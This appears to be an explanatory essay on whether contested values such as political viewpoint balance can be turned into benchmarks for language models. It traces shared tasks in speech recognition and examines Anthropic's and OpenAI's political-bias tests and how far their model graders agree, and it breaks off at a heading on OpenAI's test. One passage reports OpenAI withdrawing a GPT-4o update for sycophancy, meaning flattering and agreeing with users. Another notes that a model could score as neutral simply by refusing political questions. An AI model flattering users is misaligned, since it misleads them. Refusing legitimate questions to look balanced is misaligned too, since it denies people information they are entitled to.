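# Turning Contested Values into Benchmarks for AI Developers

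## Benchmarks, training targets and contested values

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run each new model on many benchmarks and treat higher scores as progress. Most benchmarks measure abilities, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) extend the practice to viewpoint balance, the fair treatment of opposing political or moral views. Researchers disagree about whether developers can use a viewpoint balance score as a target, as they do a mathematics score.

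### What a benchmark consists of

Every benchmark stands in for something that nobody can measure directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Measuring what Matters* with GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its items are grade-school word problems. The scoring rule is exact match, so an answer passes only if it equals the stored correct answer. The score is the share of items that pass. The stored answers form the answer key, which researchers also call ground truth.

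Exact match is easy and quick to run, and 81% of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied on it at least in part. It doesn't work for essays, because a good essay can be worded in countless ways. For open-ended answers, developers often use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's responses by written instructions. OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, to score answers to about 500 politically slanted and neutral questions, from 0 for no bias to 1 for extreme bias. The company also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard. Even these reference answers did not score zero under the grader's strict instructions, whereas a mathematics answer key gets full marks by definition.

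Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. If a test of political neutrality counted only partisan statements, a model that refused every political question would get a perfect score. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists refusal among eight ways to approximate neutrality, but also points out that it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. The test's validity therefore depends on whether one accepts refusal as neutral.

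A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that models went from 40% to over 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. Tests of viewpoint balance may be close to saturation from the start. When Anthropic published its own in November 2025, four of the six models it compared already scored between 94% and 97%. Those scores could mean either that the models were nearly as balanced as a model can be or that the test was too easy to show whether they were.

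### Measuring a model and optimizing against the measure

Running a benchmark once on a finished model measures the model without changing it. Optimizing against a benchmark means changing a model's training, instructions or design to raise its score. Machine learning traditionally separates the two by dividing the data into a training set, which developers may use however they like, and a test set, which is used only to rank the results. In the strictest arrangement, a held-out test, the organizers keep the test items from developers until scoring.

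In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt recalls that researchers put their test sets on the internet for everyone to use, against the advice of statisticians, and that the rankings held up surprisingly well. He is less confident about language models, because they learn from enormous collections of web text and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembled the test. A weaker model may score higher simply because its training data was closer to the test.

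This worry rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. A score only partly matches the property it is meant to measure, so a developer under pressure can raise the score without improving the property. For example, if a test of balance compared the length of two answers, padding the shorter one would be enough to pass.

The harm from an unreliable score depends on how the score is used. The Stanford AIMS Lab separates formative use, in which a score guides development, from summative use, in which it certifies a finished system. A developer misled by a formative score wastes a training cycle pursuing a gain that wasn't real, while a misleading certificate harms users who had no part in the measurement. Scores for political balance have both uses, since developers use them to guide development and publish them as evidence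 that the public can trust a model.

### Three routes from a score to a model

Reinforcement learning is the most thorough way to act on a score. The model writes responses to a request, a grader gives each response a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the well-rewarded ones more likely. Anthropic has used this method since early 2024 to instil what it calls character traits. One trait describes answers from which a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The reward measures how closely a response matches the written traits, while the company's benchmark is a separate test with its own items and grading instructions, so a model could improve on the traits without improving on the benchmark. OpenAI ties training and evaluation more closely, writing that it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models.

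Changing a model's written instructions costs much less than retraining it. Developers place a text called the system prompt before the start of every conversation, and the model's responses depend on it as they do on the rest of the conversation. Because the model's parameters stay the same, a developer can revise the text overnight and rerun the benchmark the next day. Anthropic put its rules for political even-handedness into the system prompt of its own chatbot, Claude, and found that the prompt can make a substantial difference, though not dependably. Other companies that build products on Claude need not adopt those rules. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt moved many models to a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

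A developer can also produce several versions of a model and release the one with the best score. This raises the released model's score even when the developer has learned nothing about how to build a better model, because the best of several scores is higher than their average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates the effect for Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In a simulation, a developer who privately tested 20 variants and published only the best gained about 50 points over one who submitted a single model. On the site's scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning roughly 57% of votes.

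Choosing by score also means that qualities without a score count for little. In spring 2025 OpenAI had a candidate update for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Its evaluations were positive and users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The company released the update and soon withdrew it because it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. None of the tests used to decide on the release had tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI later said the decision was the wrong call.

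### Properties whose definition people dispute

People who disagree about whether a transcript is accurate can usually settle the matter by replaying the recording. Conventions settle the remaining disputes, such as whether to write "gonna" or "going to", and nobody's moral outlook is at stake. However, two readers may agree that everything in an answer about abortion is true and still disagree about whether it is fair. Rereading it will not resolve their disagreement if one thinks a fair answer starts from the life of the fetus and the other thinks it starts from the freedom of the woman.

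Viewpoint balance and harmlessness are contested value properties, meaning qualities of a model's behavior whose definitions reasonable people dispute because their values differ. Such properties are not rare in AI testing. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, and they judged nearly half of those definitions contested. That share also includes definitions disputed for other reasons. Researchers argue about what "reasoning" is, for example, and can do so even when they share the same values.

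Errors in an ordinary benchmark tend to get fixed once someone looks. In a guide, Anthropic recounts that one of its models scored 42% on CORE-Bench until a researcher noticed several faults, including a scoring rule that rejected 96.12 where the key read 96.124991. No one defended the old rule, and the score was 95% after repairs to the test and a less restrictive software setup. The guide also recommends items on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, but experts cannot be counted on to agree when the property being tested is a contested value.

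Detailed grading instructions can lead graders to agree on whether an answer meets those instructions. In Anthropic's test of political balance, the model graders Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 reached the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But a critic may think that the instructions describe the wrong thing. The agreement is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request.

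### Five meanings of balance in one pair of answers

An invented example shows how far the meanings of "balanced" can diverge. One user asks a chatbot for a short persuasive case for taxing companies on their carbon emissions, and another asks for the case against. Both answers are 200 words long and end with a one-sentence concession to the other side. The case for the tax is that companies would pay for damage they now impose on others, and that the government could return the revenue to households. The case against uses a story about a truck driver who can no longer afford fuel and cites a nonexistent study of job losses. In a second version, the developer removes the story and the false study without replacing them.

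| Meaning of "balanced" | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Pass: 200 words each | Fail: 200 words for, 140 against |
| Equal persuasiveness | Fail: the case against sways twice as many undecided readers | Pass: both cases sway the same number |
| Equal caveats | Pass: one each | Pass: one each |
| Equal approval from both sides | Pass: 60% of the tax's supporters and 60% of its opponents approve of the pair | Fail: 66% of supporters approve, 52% of opponents |
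| Fidelity to the evidence | Fail: one invented study | Pass |

Removing a falsehood made the pair fail two tests it had previously passed. A developer who reports only one row of the table could call either version balanced.

Answer length is easy to measure, but Anthropic considers it an insufficient test because one answer can use far more persuasive language than another of the same length. The company also warns against requiring too much symmetry, because almost no model would pass if "although" had to appear in the same place in both answers.

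Equal persuasiveness seems less fair when one side has better arguments. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, hold that better arguments should be more persuasive, so a chatbot could equalize the effect only by weakening them. They instead propose a standard of maximum equal approval, the highest approval attainable from opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. Equality alone is not enough because an answer that both sides detest would also meet it. High approval from both sides is hard to obtain because of the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

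Approval also doesn't show that an answer is accurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so supporters of the tax would mark down an answer that included a dubious study. In the invented example, they didn't notice the problem. Stray and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether real readers would do better.

Fidelity to the evidence rules out what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", which means presenting a weakly supported view as the equal of a well-supported one. But evidence on how much a tax reduces emissions or adds to fuel bills does not determine how much weight an answer should give to each effect.

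Real models also rank differently depending on the measure. Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness, which it defines as giving equally helpful responses to matched requests from opposing sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 66%. But Llama 4 Maverick ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate measure of how often responses acknowledged opposing views.

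### The question and three positions on it

Researchers in speech recognition and translation made rapid progress once they agreed on common tests. Can AI developers make similar progress on a contested value, such as viewpoint balance, by turning it into a benchmark and training towards it?

OpenAI and Anthropic treat viewpoint balance as an engineering target, where a developer writes down what balance requires, builds an automatic test for it and improves the model against that test. OpenAI describes translating principles "into a measurable signal". Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias but still wants the industry to settle on a shared standard.

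Stray and colleagues would have people on opposing sides of an issue judge a model's answers. The developer would still have a score to maximize, but it would be based on those people's approval rather than the developer's own idea of a fair answer.

A more skeptical position holds that contested values have no established right answers for a benchmark to score against. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that the task defines success in a game of Go, whereas people have to work out through deliberation what counts as an aligned or safe system. They do not want to abandon benchmarks, but they fear that a field which starts optimizing before that deliberation will make fast progress towards whichever definition caught on first.

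## How shared tests drove progress in speech and language technology

A shared task is a research problem on which many groups compete using the same data, test and scoring rule. Speech and language researchers in the United States adopted shared tasks in the 1980s, after funders had lost faith in their field. Developers who want to turn viewpoint balance into a benchmark hope to repeat the progress that shared tasks brought.

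### Pierce against translation and speech recognition

By the mid-1960s the United States government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. The agencies paying for it wanted independent advice, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee.

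ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and nobody was about to. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed human editors to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human ones. Unedited machine translations were worse. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and in one experiment, people read machine-translated physics papers 21% more slowly than human translations, with 29% lower comprehension.

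The committee compared this output with sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal." The 1954 translations were easier to read than those made ten years later, because the demonstrators had used simple or selected sentences. Officials who watched such a demonstration had little way to check it, because the government had no reliable measure of translation quality. ALPAC recommended work on practical evaluation methods, but the main effect of its report was to end most of the funding. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a few American institutions that still had translation projects.

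Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Liberman quotes it at length in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a leading speech researcher. Pierce estimated that the machines of the day could get about 95% right with a small vocabulary and few speakers. He thought that recognizing ordinary speech would take a machine with a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He accused the field of winning money through "deceit" and "glamour", and compared its members to mad inventors. He also called the work "an experience, not an experiment", complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and that nobody learned anything the next project could use.

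Liberman judges the letter even more devastating than the ALPAC report. According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Most other American groups left the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognizing isolated words from a single known speaker.

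### Funding on condition of measurement

IBM was an exception. Frederick Jelinek, the subject of Liberman's obituary, joined the company in 1972 and led an attempt at general dictation. His team used one fixed set of recordings for training and another for testing, ran rival algorithms on them and scored the results by computer. Liberman sees this as the way out of Pierce's trap, because a researcher who changes one component and reruns the same test has done an experiment, even if no one yet has a scientific theory of speech.

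Charles Wayne brought the idea of shared tests to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, when he started a new speech program there in the mid-1980s. Research groups in the program competed using the same training material and scoring rule. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) list two further protections against glamour and deceit: a neutral agency applied the scoring rule, and participants had to reveal their methods. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) doubt that anyone in America could have gotten funding for any other kind of program at the time.

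Many researchers disliked the arrangement at first. Frequent tests, they complained, made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten.

### The tests of March 1987

Two groups, Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN, prepared for the March 1987 tests. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory that was not competing, wrote the rules. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes them in detail.

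The work began with a shared set of recordings called Resource Management. BBN wrote 2,200 sentences of the kind naval staff might use to query a database about ships, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The organizers set aside about half of the recordings for training and the rest for tests. They had planned to test each type of recognizer on 1,200 recordings, but processing that many would have taken too long, so they used 100. These came from ten speakers reading ten sentences each for recognizers designed to understand unfamiliar speakers, and from four speakers reading 25 each for recognizers trained on a particular person's voice.

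The two groups received the test recordings in the last week of February, shortly before the meeting where they were to report. They had to process all 100 sentences and count every one, including any that their recognizer could not recognize at all. They also had to run the test twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, and once with any of about 1,000 words allowed to come next. Because the groups could change nothing else between the runs, the difference in scores showed how much of a score came from the grammar and how much from recognizing sounds.

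A demonstration with live speakers accompanied the recorded test. Visitors went to both sites and each read 30 sentences into the same model of microphone that Texas Instruments had used. Where the recognizer had to finish one sentence before the speaker read the next, it processed only three to five sentences in half an hour.

Scoring by computer required agreement on what counted as a word. "Hong Kong" counted as one word, "Bering Strait" as two, and the year 1987 as three ("nineteen", "eighty" and "seven"). These choices were arbitrary, but both groups used the same ones, so no system lost marks for a disagreement about spelling. At the March meeting the groups reported their scores and described their grammars, system designs and hardware. The Bureau then received the data for its own analysis.

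The procedure was looser than later accounts suggest. Each group could score itself with its own software if it followed the general rules. The test recordings were new to both groups, but the sentences came from a list of 2,200 that both already had and had in some cases fitted their grammars to. The rules prohibited tuning a system on the test recordings but allowed repeated runs to compare grammars and algorithms. Pallett acknowledged that such extensive reuse amounted to training on the test. The ten strangers also spoke only 836 words in all, so a recognizer with a true error rate of 10% could easily have scored a percentage point higher or lower by chance.

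### Word error rate

The standard score in speech recognition became the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recognizer's output with the reference, which is the correct transcript, in the way that requires the fewest corrections. It then counts the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the extra words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

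Suppose a speaker says, "Show me all the ships that left Hong-Kong for San-Diego before noon on the second of May and their speeds." With each city counted as one word, the reference has 20 words. The recognizer writes "chips" for "ships" (a substitution), leaves out "all" (a deletion) and adds "top" before "speeds" (an insertion). The word error rate is 3/20, or 15%.

In March 1987 the groups had to report the percentage of reference words they got right, which in this example is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Reporting insertions at the word level was optional, so a recognizer could have raised its percentage of correct words by filling its output with extra guesses. Under the word error rate, an extra word counts as much as a missing one, and the rate can exceed 100% if the output contains enough extra words.

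The formula treats all words alike. Turning "ships" into "chips" would ruin a database query, while dropping "all" would probably do no harm, but each adds five points. Researchers accepted this crudeness because the count needed no judgment, so anyone with the reference and the output would get the same number.

### From naval queries to newspaper dictation

The Resource Management task lasted about five years. Doddington, in *CSR Corpus Development*, credits work on it and on a companion set of recordings with the first serious advances towards recognizing speech from speakers a system had never heard. But those advances also exposed the task's limits. The language was artificial, people read aloud instead of talking, and a recognizer did not have to understand what was said.

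DARPA's next task, the Airline Travel Information System, dealt with all three problems. People asked a database about flights in their own words, with no restriction on vocabulary. This was much closer to real use, but spontaneous speech cost too much to collect and transcribe in the quantities researchers wanted. The program therefore added a dictation task in which most speakers read from the *Wall Street Journal*. About 50 million words of the newspaper were already available electronically, and the text a speaker read could serve as the transcript, apart from slips of the tongue. The designers kept some spontaneous dictation, mainly for testing.

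As tasks became more varied, groups found it harder to agree on a common test. Before a trial run in February 1992, some members of the organizing committee wanted no limits on training data, so that groups could improve their scores in any way they liked. Others wanted everyone to train on the same recordings, so that a better score would indicate a better method. The committee could only recommend several alternatives.

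It found a better compromise for the November 1993 tests, in which 11 research groups took part. In *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues describe a central test that every group had to enter and nine optional tests of particular problems, such as background noise or foreign accents. In the central test, each group ran its system twice. For the first run, it could use any training data. The second run limited the training recordings, to about 62 hours of speech in the larger version, and required a prescribed statistical model of which words tend to follow which. The first score showed what the best systems could do, and the second allowed a fair comparison of how well the systems modeled sounds.

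The organizers offered an optional test of whether progress carried over to new material. It used text from the *San Jose Mercury*, a newspaper the recognizers had not been trained on, but no group chose to enter.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Bureau became in 1988, kept a chart of error rates. IARPA (2011), a research agency of the US intelligence services, reproduced it. The chart begins in 1988 with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and moves through 5,000 and 20,000 words to air travel queries, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. It puts human transcribers' errors at 2% to 4%. Error rates on a task typically fell from one test to the next, and then a harder task started at a higher rate. The average error rate across all tasks would have hidden this progress. It was visible only because, as Kubala and colleagues stress, the definition of each test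 stayed the same for several years.

### Why did it work?

Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the biggest benefits were unintended. In a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he described the tests as a safeguard against fraud that also sped up scientific communication and lowered barriers to entry. A newcomer no longer had to invent a problem, record hundreds of speakers and persuade others that the results meant something. When a rival's method scored better, everyone could see that it was worth copying. Funders saw evidence of gradual improvement during the long period when no popular product justified the expense.

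The growth from two groups in March 1987 to 11 in November 1993 is consistent with this account, although DARPA's money must also have attracted participants. The benefits took a long time to reach the public. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes surveys from 1997 and 2003 in which speech experts said, both times, that the milestones they were asked about were about a decade away. Shared tests kept the research honest and funded, but the products that eventually arrived also depended on faster computers, larger collections of data and the smartphone.

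The statistician David Donoho puts more weight on researchers reusing each other's code. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), he attributes the recent speed of machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines shared data, shared code and public challenges with an agreed score. A researcher can download a competitor's program, change it and find out the same day whether the change helped. The groups of 1987 had the data and the challenge but shared descriptions of their methods instead of programs, so a rival might need months to rebuild a method before improving it. If Donoho is right, publishing a test without the code behind the best scores loses much of the benefit.

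Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the process as a search that ignores its ultimate goals, because hill climbing towards them is impossible. Hill climbing means always making a change that brings the goal closer, so it works only when researchers can tell which changes do that. Nobody in 1987 could have said which changes to a system for recognizing spoken naval queries would lead towards a voice assistant, so researchers tried many variations and built on the ones that scored well. This precedent is less encouraging for viewpoint balance than it may seem, because such a search can produce impressive results without producing the particular result a developer wants, such as a balanced model.

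### Tests that should have worn out

Liberman and Donoho explain why shared tests spread good ideas quickly, but not why the scores stayed trustworthy while thousands of people tried to raise them. Moritz Hardt finds this aspect of public test sets' success puzzling.

One danger is that researchers publish only their best result, as developers can on Chatbot Arena. Suppose that 1,000 image-recognition models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently. On a test of 10,000 images, the luckiest would score about 91% despite being no better than the others. Using each score to design the next attempt could inflate the result far more.

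More than 15,000 papers have reported results on the same test set from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of frogs, trucks and eight other categories. Yet in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. Researchers then built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web material and retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch. The models came out in the same order. Their accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so the ranking was more reliable than any individual score.

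Hardt attributes much of this to luck and does not expect it to last. Language models are usually ranked on many tasks at once, and combining the results is like combining votes. Adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which of the strong ones ranks first. A test of political balance that averages over many topics could have the same weakness.

### Progress by setting theory aside

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) presents the same history as a trade-off. It distinguishes "organic" from "formal" evaluation. Organic evaluation is the slow process of peer review, citation and imitation, in which scientists weigh a claim's accuracy along with its simplicity, theoretical interest and other merits. Formal evaluation reduces these merits to one or a few numbers, which gives a quick, clear answer about whatever the numbers measure.

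"From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture" argues that before the late 1980s, artificial intelligence had many rival theories of thinking and no good way to decide between them. With benchmarks, a group that modeled grammar by hand and a group that counted word sequences could enter the same test without agreeing on what language is, and the group with the lower error rate won. Progress became rapid after government funders narrowed the aim to predictive accuracy on practical tasks. The drawback was a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger deep learning models, with little reward for work on systems that would be easier to explain or use less energy.

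*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the later version of the paper, emphasizes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks favored accuracy, at which large models excelled. Those models were also so opaque that experts found them harder to assess in other ways, which made the field more dependent on benchmarks. This is a stronger explanation than a one-time government intervention because it accounts for why the narrowing continued long after DARPA's original program. However, it rests on interviews, archives and publication data, and there is no way to observe how the field would have developed without benchmarks.

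Church and Liberman see some benefit in the narrowing. Neural networks were out of fashion for years, and skeptics had no way to find out whether the idea was any good. Shared benchmarks gave its supporters a way to prove their case. But Church and Liberman also complain that publications now offer better numbers and less insight, and are turning the literature into "a giant leaderboard".

Speech researchers could set aside their theories of language because the test did not measure them. That part of the precedent is hard to apply to a contested value, because a test of viewpoint balance, for instance, has to adopt one of the disputed definitions of balance.

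### Conditions for a successful shared task

Most of these competing explanations assume an answer key that the participants accept. In speech recognition, the answer key was the transcript, and the committee disagreed only about what to record. When its members could not agree whether speakers should say "comma" and "period" aloud, as people do when dictating, they had half the recordings made each way. Nobody had to change their mind about which words a speaker had said. Translation was already a harder case, because a sentence has many good translations and human judges disagree about their quality.

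Scoring also has to be fast and repeatable. ALPAC's evidence came from people who read translations and answered questions about them, which is too slow for a researcher who wants to try ten changes in a week. A computer can calculate word error rate in moments and get the same result each time. Model graders are now nearly as convenient for scoring essays and political answers, so this is probably the easiest condition for a test of viewpoint balance to meet.

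The Bureau of Standards could act as a neutral scorekeeper because it had no entry in the competition. Its successor, NIST, went further in TREC, a long-running series of tests for text search, whose participants sign a form agreeing not to advertise their results. This lets a group enter an experimental system and do badly without competitors using the result in their marketing. It is less obvious who could score tests of political balance, because people would also have to trust the scorekeeper's politics.

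Open methods let others learn from the systems in a ranking. If a company publishes its score but keeps its training methods secret, competitors can try to beat the score but can't build on the work. Keeping the test secret seems to have mattered less than sharing methods. The field advanced even though the sentences of 1987 were known in advance and the image collections were public, but Hardt's doubts about language models are a reason not to rely on that again.

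Finally, a better score has to go with a more useful system. Church and Liberman warn that benchmarks make systems look better than they are when the training and test items come from the same source, and they describe one that a program can beat by something like counting cards. Its designers took known relations between words, such as synonyms, and split them at random into training and test sets. If the training set links "car" to "auto" and "auto" to "automobile", the missing link between "car" and "automobile" is probably in the test set. A program can score remarkably well by looking for these missing links, but it is unclear whether it would help anyone extend a dictionary. Dictation users could tell when a high-scoring system worked badly, because they saw the wrong words on the screen and had to correct them. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax and gets a slanted answer may never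 notice the slant.

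## The case for treating viewpoint balance as an engineering target

A person who asks a chatbot to argue for gun control doesn't see what it writes for someone who wants the case against, but its developer can send both requests and compare the answers. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an automatic test that varies the political slant of a request and scores the responses. Both companies want to use such scores to improve their models. Their argument starts from the fact that developers already train models towards some idea of balance, whether or not anyone measures the result.

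### A target that already exists

One of the traits Anthropic rewards in training is respect for "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". It also wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. Another company could reasonably pick different traits, but if it picked none, its model would still learn political habits from its training text and from the people who rated its answers. If balance isn't measured, disputed values still get into the model, but users can't tell which ones and developers can't tell whether their training worked.

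A score also gives engineers a more specific problem to work on than the complaint that ChatGPT is biased. OpenAI designed its "measurable signal" to show whether bias occurs, under what conditions and in what form. If a model gives its own opinions mainly when the user is angry, for example, engineers know to work on conversations with angry users. Anthropic had assessed political bias in each new model since February 2025, but by hand, which took too much labor to cover hundreds of political stances.

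Some failures count as bias under almost any definition of balance, even though people disagree about what balance is. Anthropic's example is a model that defends one position in three detailed paragraphs and offers only bullet points for the other. A developer can reduce such failures without settling what perfect balance would be. Publishing the test also lets critics rerun it and quote or try to improve its definition of balance, which they can't do with a company's assurance that its model is fair. The argument is weaker for models that already score well, because people are more likely to dispute whether their remaining failures are bias.

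### Anthropic's Paired Prompts test

Paired Prompts, which Anthropic published in November 2025, contains 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair approaches one topic from opposing political sides. For example, one pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence and telling a funny story with a political point. The topics come from 60 broad areas of US politics, according to *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's technical description of the data. The model answers each request separately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores the answers on three measures.

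Even-handedness is the main measure. The grader reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Its instructions define "better" according to the task. It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality, execution and how engaging they are, and explanations on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy.

The grader is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The scoring program reads the probability that the grader would answer "similarly helpful". A pair passes if that probability is above 0.5, and the tested model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. A pair at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99, so the score doesn't show how many pairs were close to the threshold.

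For the second measure, opposing perspectives, the grader rates each answer's caveats and counterarguments from 1 (a direct argument with no qualifications) to 5 (an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out). The third measure, refusals, also has five levels, from doing exactly what the user asked to declining without offering anything useful. An answer full of caveats can still count as full compliance.

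A separate refusal score is necessary because a model can treat two requests equally by refusing both. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's rubric to new models and reprints the grader instructions it used. Under those instructions, a model that declines both requests is as consistent as one that helps with both.

### The scores of November 2025

Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from competitors. The table gives that month's scores and the approximate number of failed pairs each percentage implies. Newer models have since replaced all six.

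| Model | Even-handedness | Failed pairs out of 1,350 | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | about 40 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | about 55 | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | about 70 | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | about 80 | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | about 150 | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | about 460 | Meta's |

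Anthropic regards the top four models as similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about twice as many pairs as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the models generate new answers on each run, and Anthropic warns that results may vary by more than its reported margins of error.

The comparison was not fully equal, because both Claude models had system prompts from Anthropic instructing them to be politically even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no system prompt. GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions, though Gemini 2.5 Pro came first without any.

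Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on opposing perspectives, at 46%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. Anthropic first reported 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which put it below Llama 4, and corrected the figure 11 days later. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3%, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

Llama 4's even-handedness score is the best evidence that such a test is useful. A model that treats the two sides unequally in a third of cases seems to have a problem, however exactly even-handedness is defined. However, Llama 4's score also depended more on the choice of grader than any other model's did.

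### Why agreement between graders is not enough

To check the grader, Anthropic had other models score a sample of 250 prompts per model. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of the pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%.

These percentages look better than they are because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, since both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

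kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With 92% observed agreement and 82% chance agreement, kappa is about 0.56. Anthropic reports almost the same kappa, 0.55, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 for the two Claude models. It calls this moderate agreement and considers the human figure a better yardstick. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic also lowered Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to better match GPT-5's ratings, so some of the agreement on that measure comes from the adjustment.

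When Anthropic read the cases on which the two graders disagreed, it found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude failed such pairs. The graders had the same instructions but weighted the quality of the answers differently.

Amayuelas and colleagues found the same problem with newer models. They had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and three graders applied Anthropic's rubric to the same 2,419 pairs. One grader, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 85.9% of the pairs, while another, GPT-5.4 mini, passed 97.2%. That 11-point gap is wider than the eight-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Anthropic's table, so the choice of grader can affect a score more than the choice of model being graded.

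In 258 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated the supporting side as having received more help, while GPT-5.4 mini rated the two sides equally. Amayuelas and colleagues read 12 of these pairs and agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 11. In some of them, the answer listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4 mini seems to have counted any substantial text as help. The third grader, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers almost 13 points more even-handed than the other two graders did, and it applied the refusal scale in reverse. Although the failure rate varied by grader, all three found the failures concentrated in the same topics, above all gender, immigration and climate change, and favoring the same side.

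Even if graders agreed perfectly, that would not establish construct validity, because their instructions may describe the wrong thing. Graders trained on similar text may also share a bias, such as finding one side's usual arguments more persuasive.

The lower agreement among people isn't necessarily a fault either. Two people may disagree about whether a pair of arguments is equally persuasive because one person supports the policy and the other opposes it. A model grader avoids this disagreement by judging persuasiveness the same way every time, but its judgment may be closer to one person's view than the other's. Anthropic doesn't break down its human graders' verdicts by the graders' politics, so it's unclear how much of their disagreement came from political differences.

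### OpenAI's test of slanted questions

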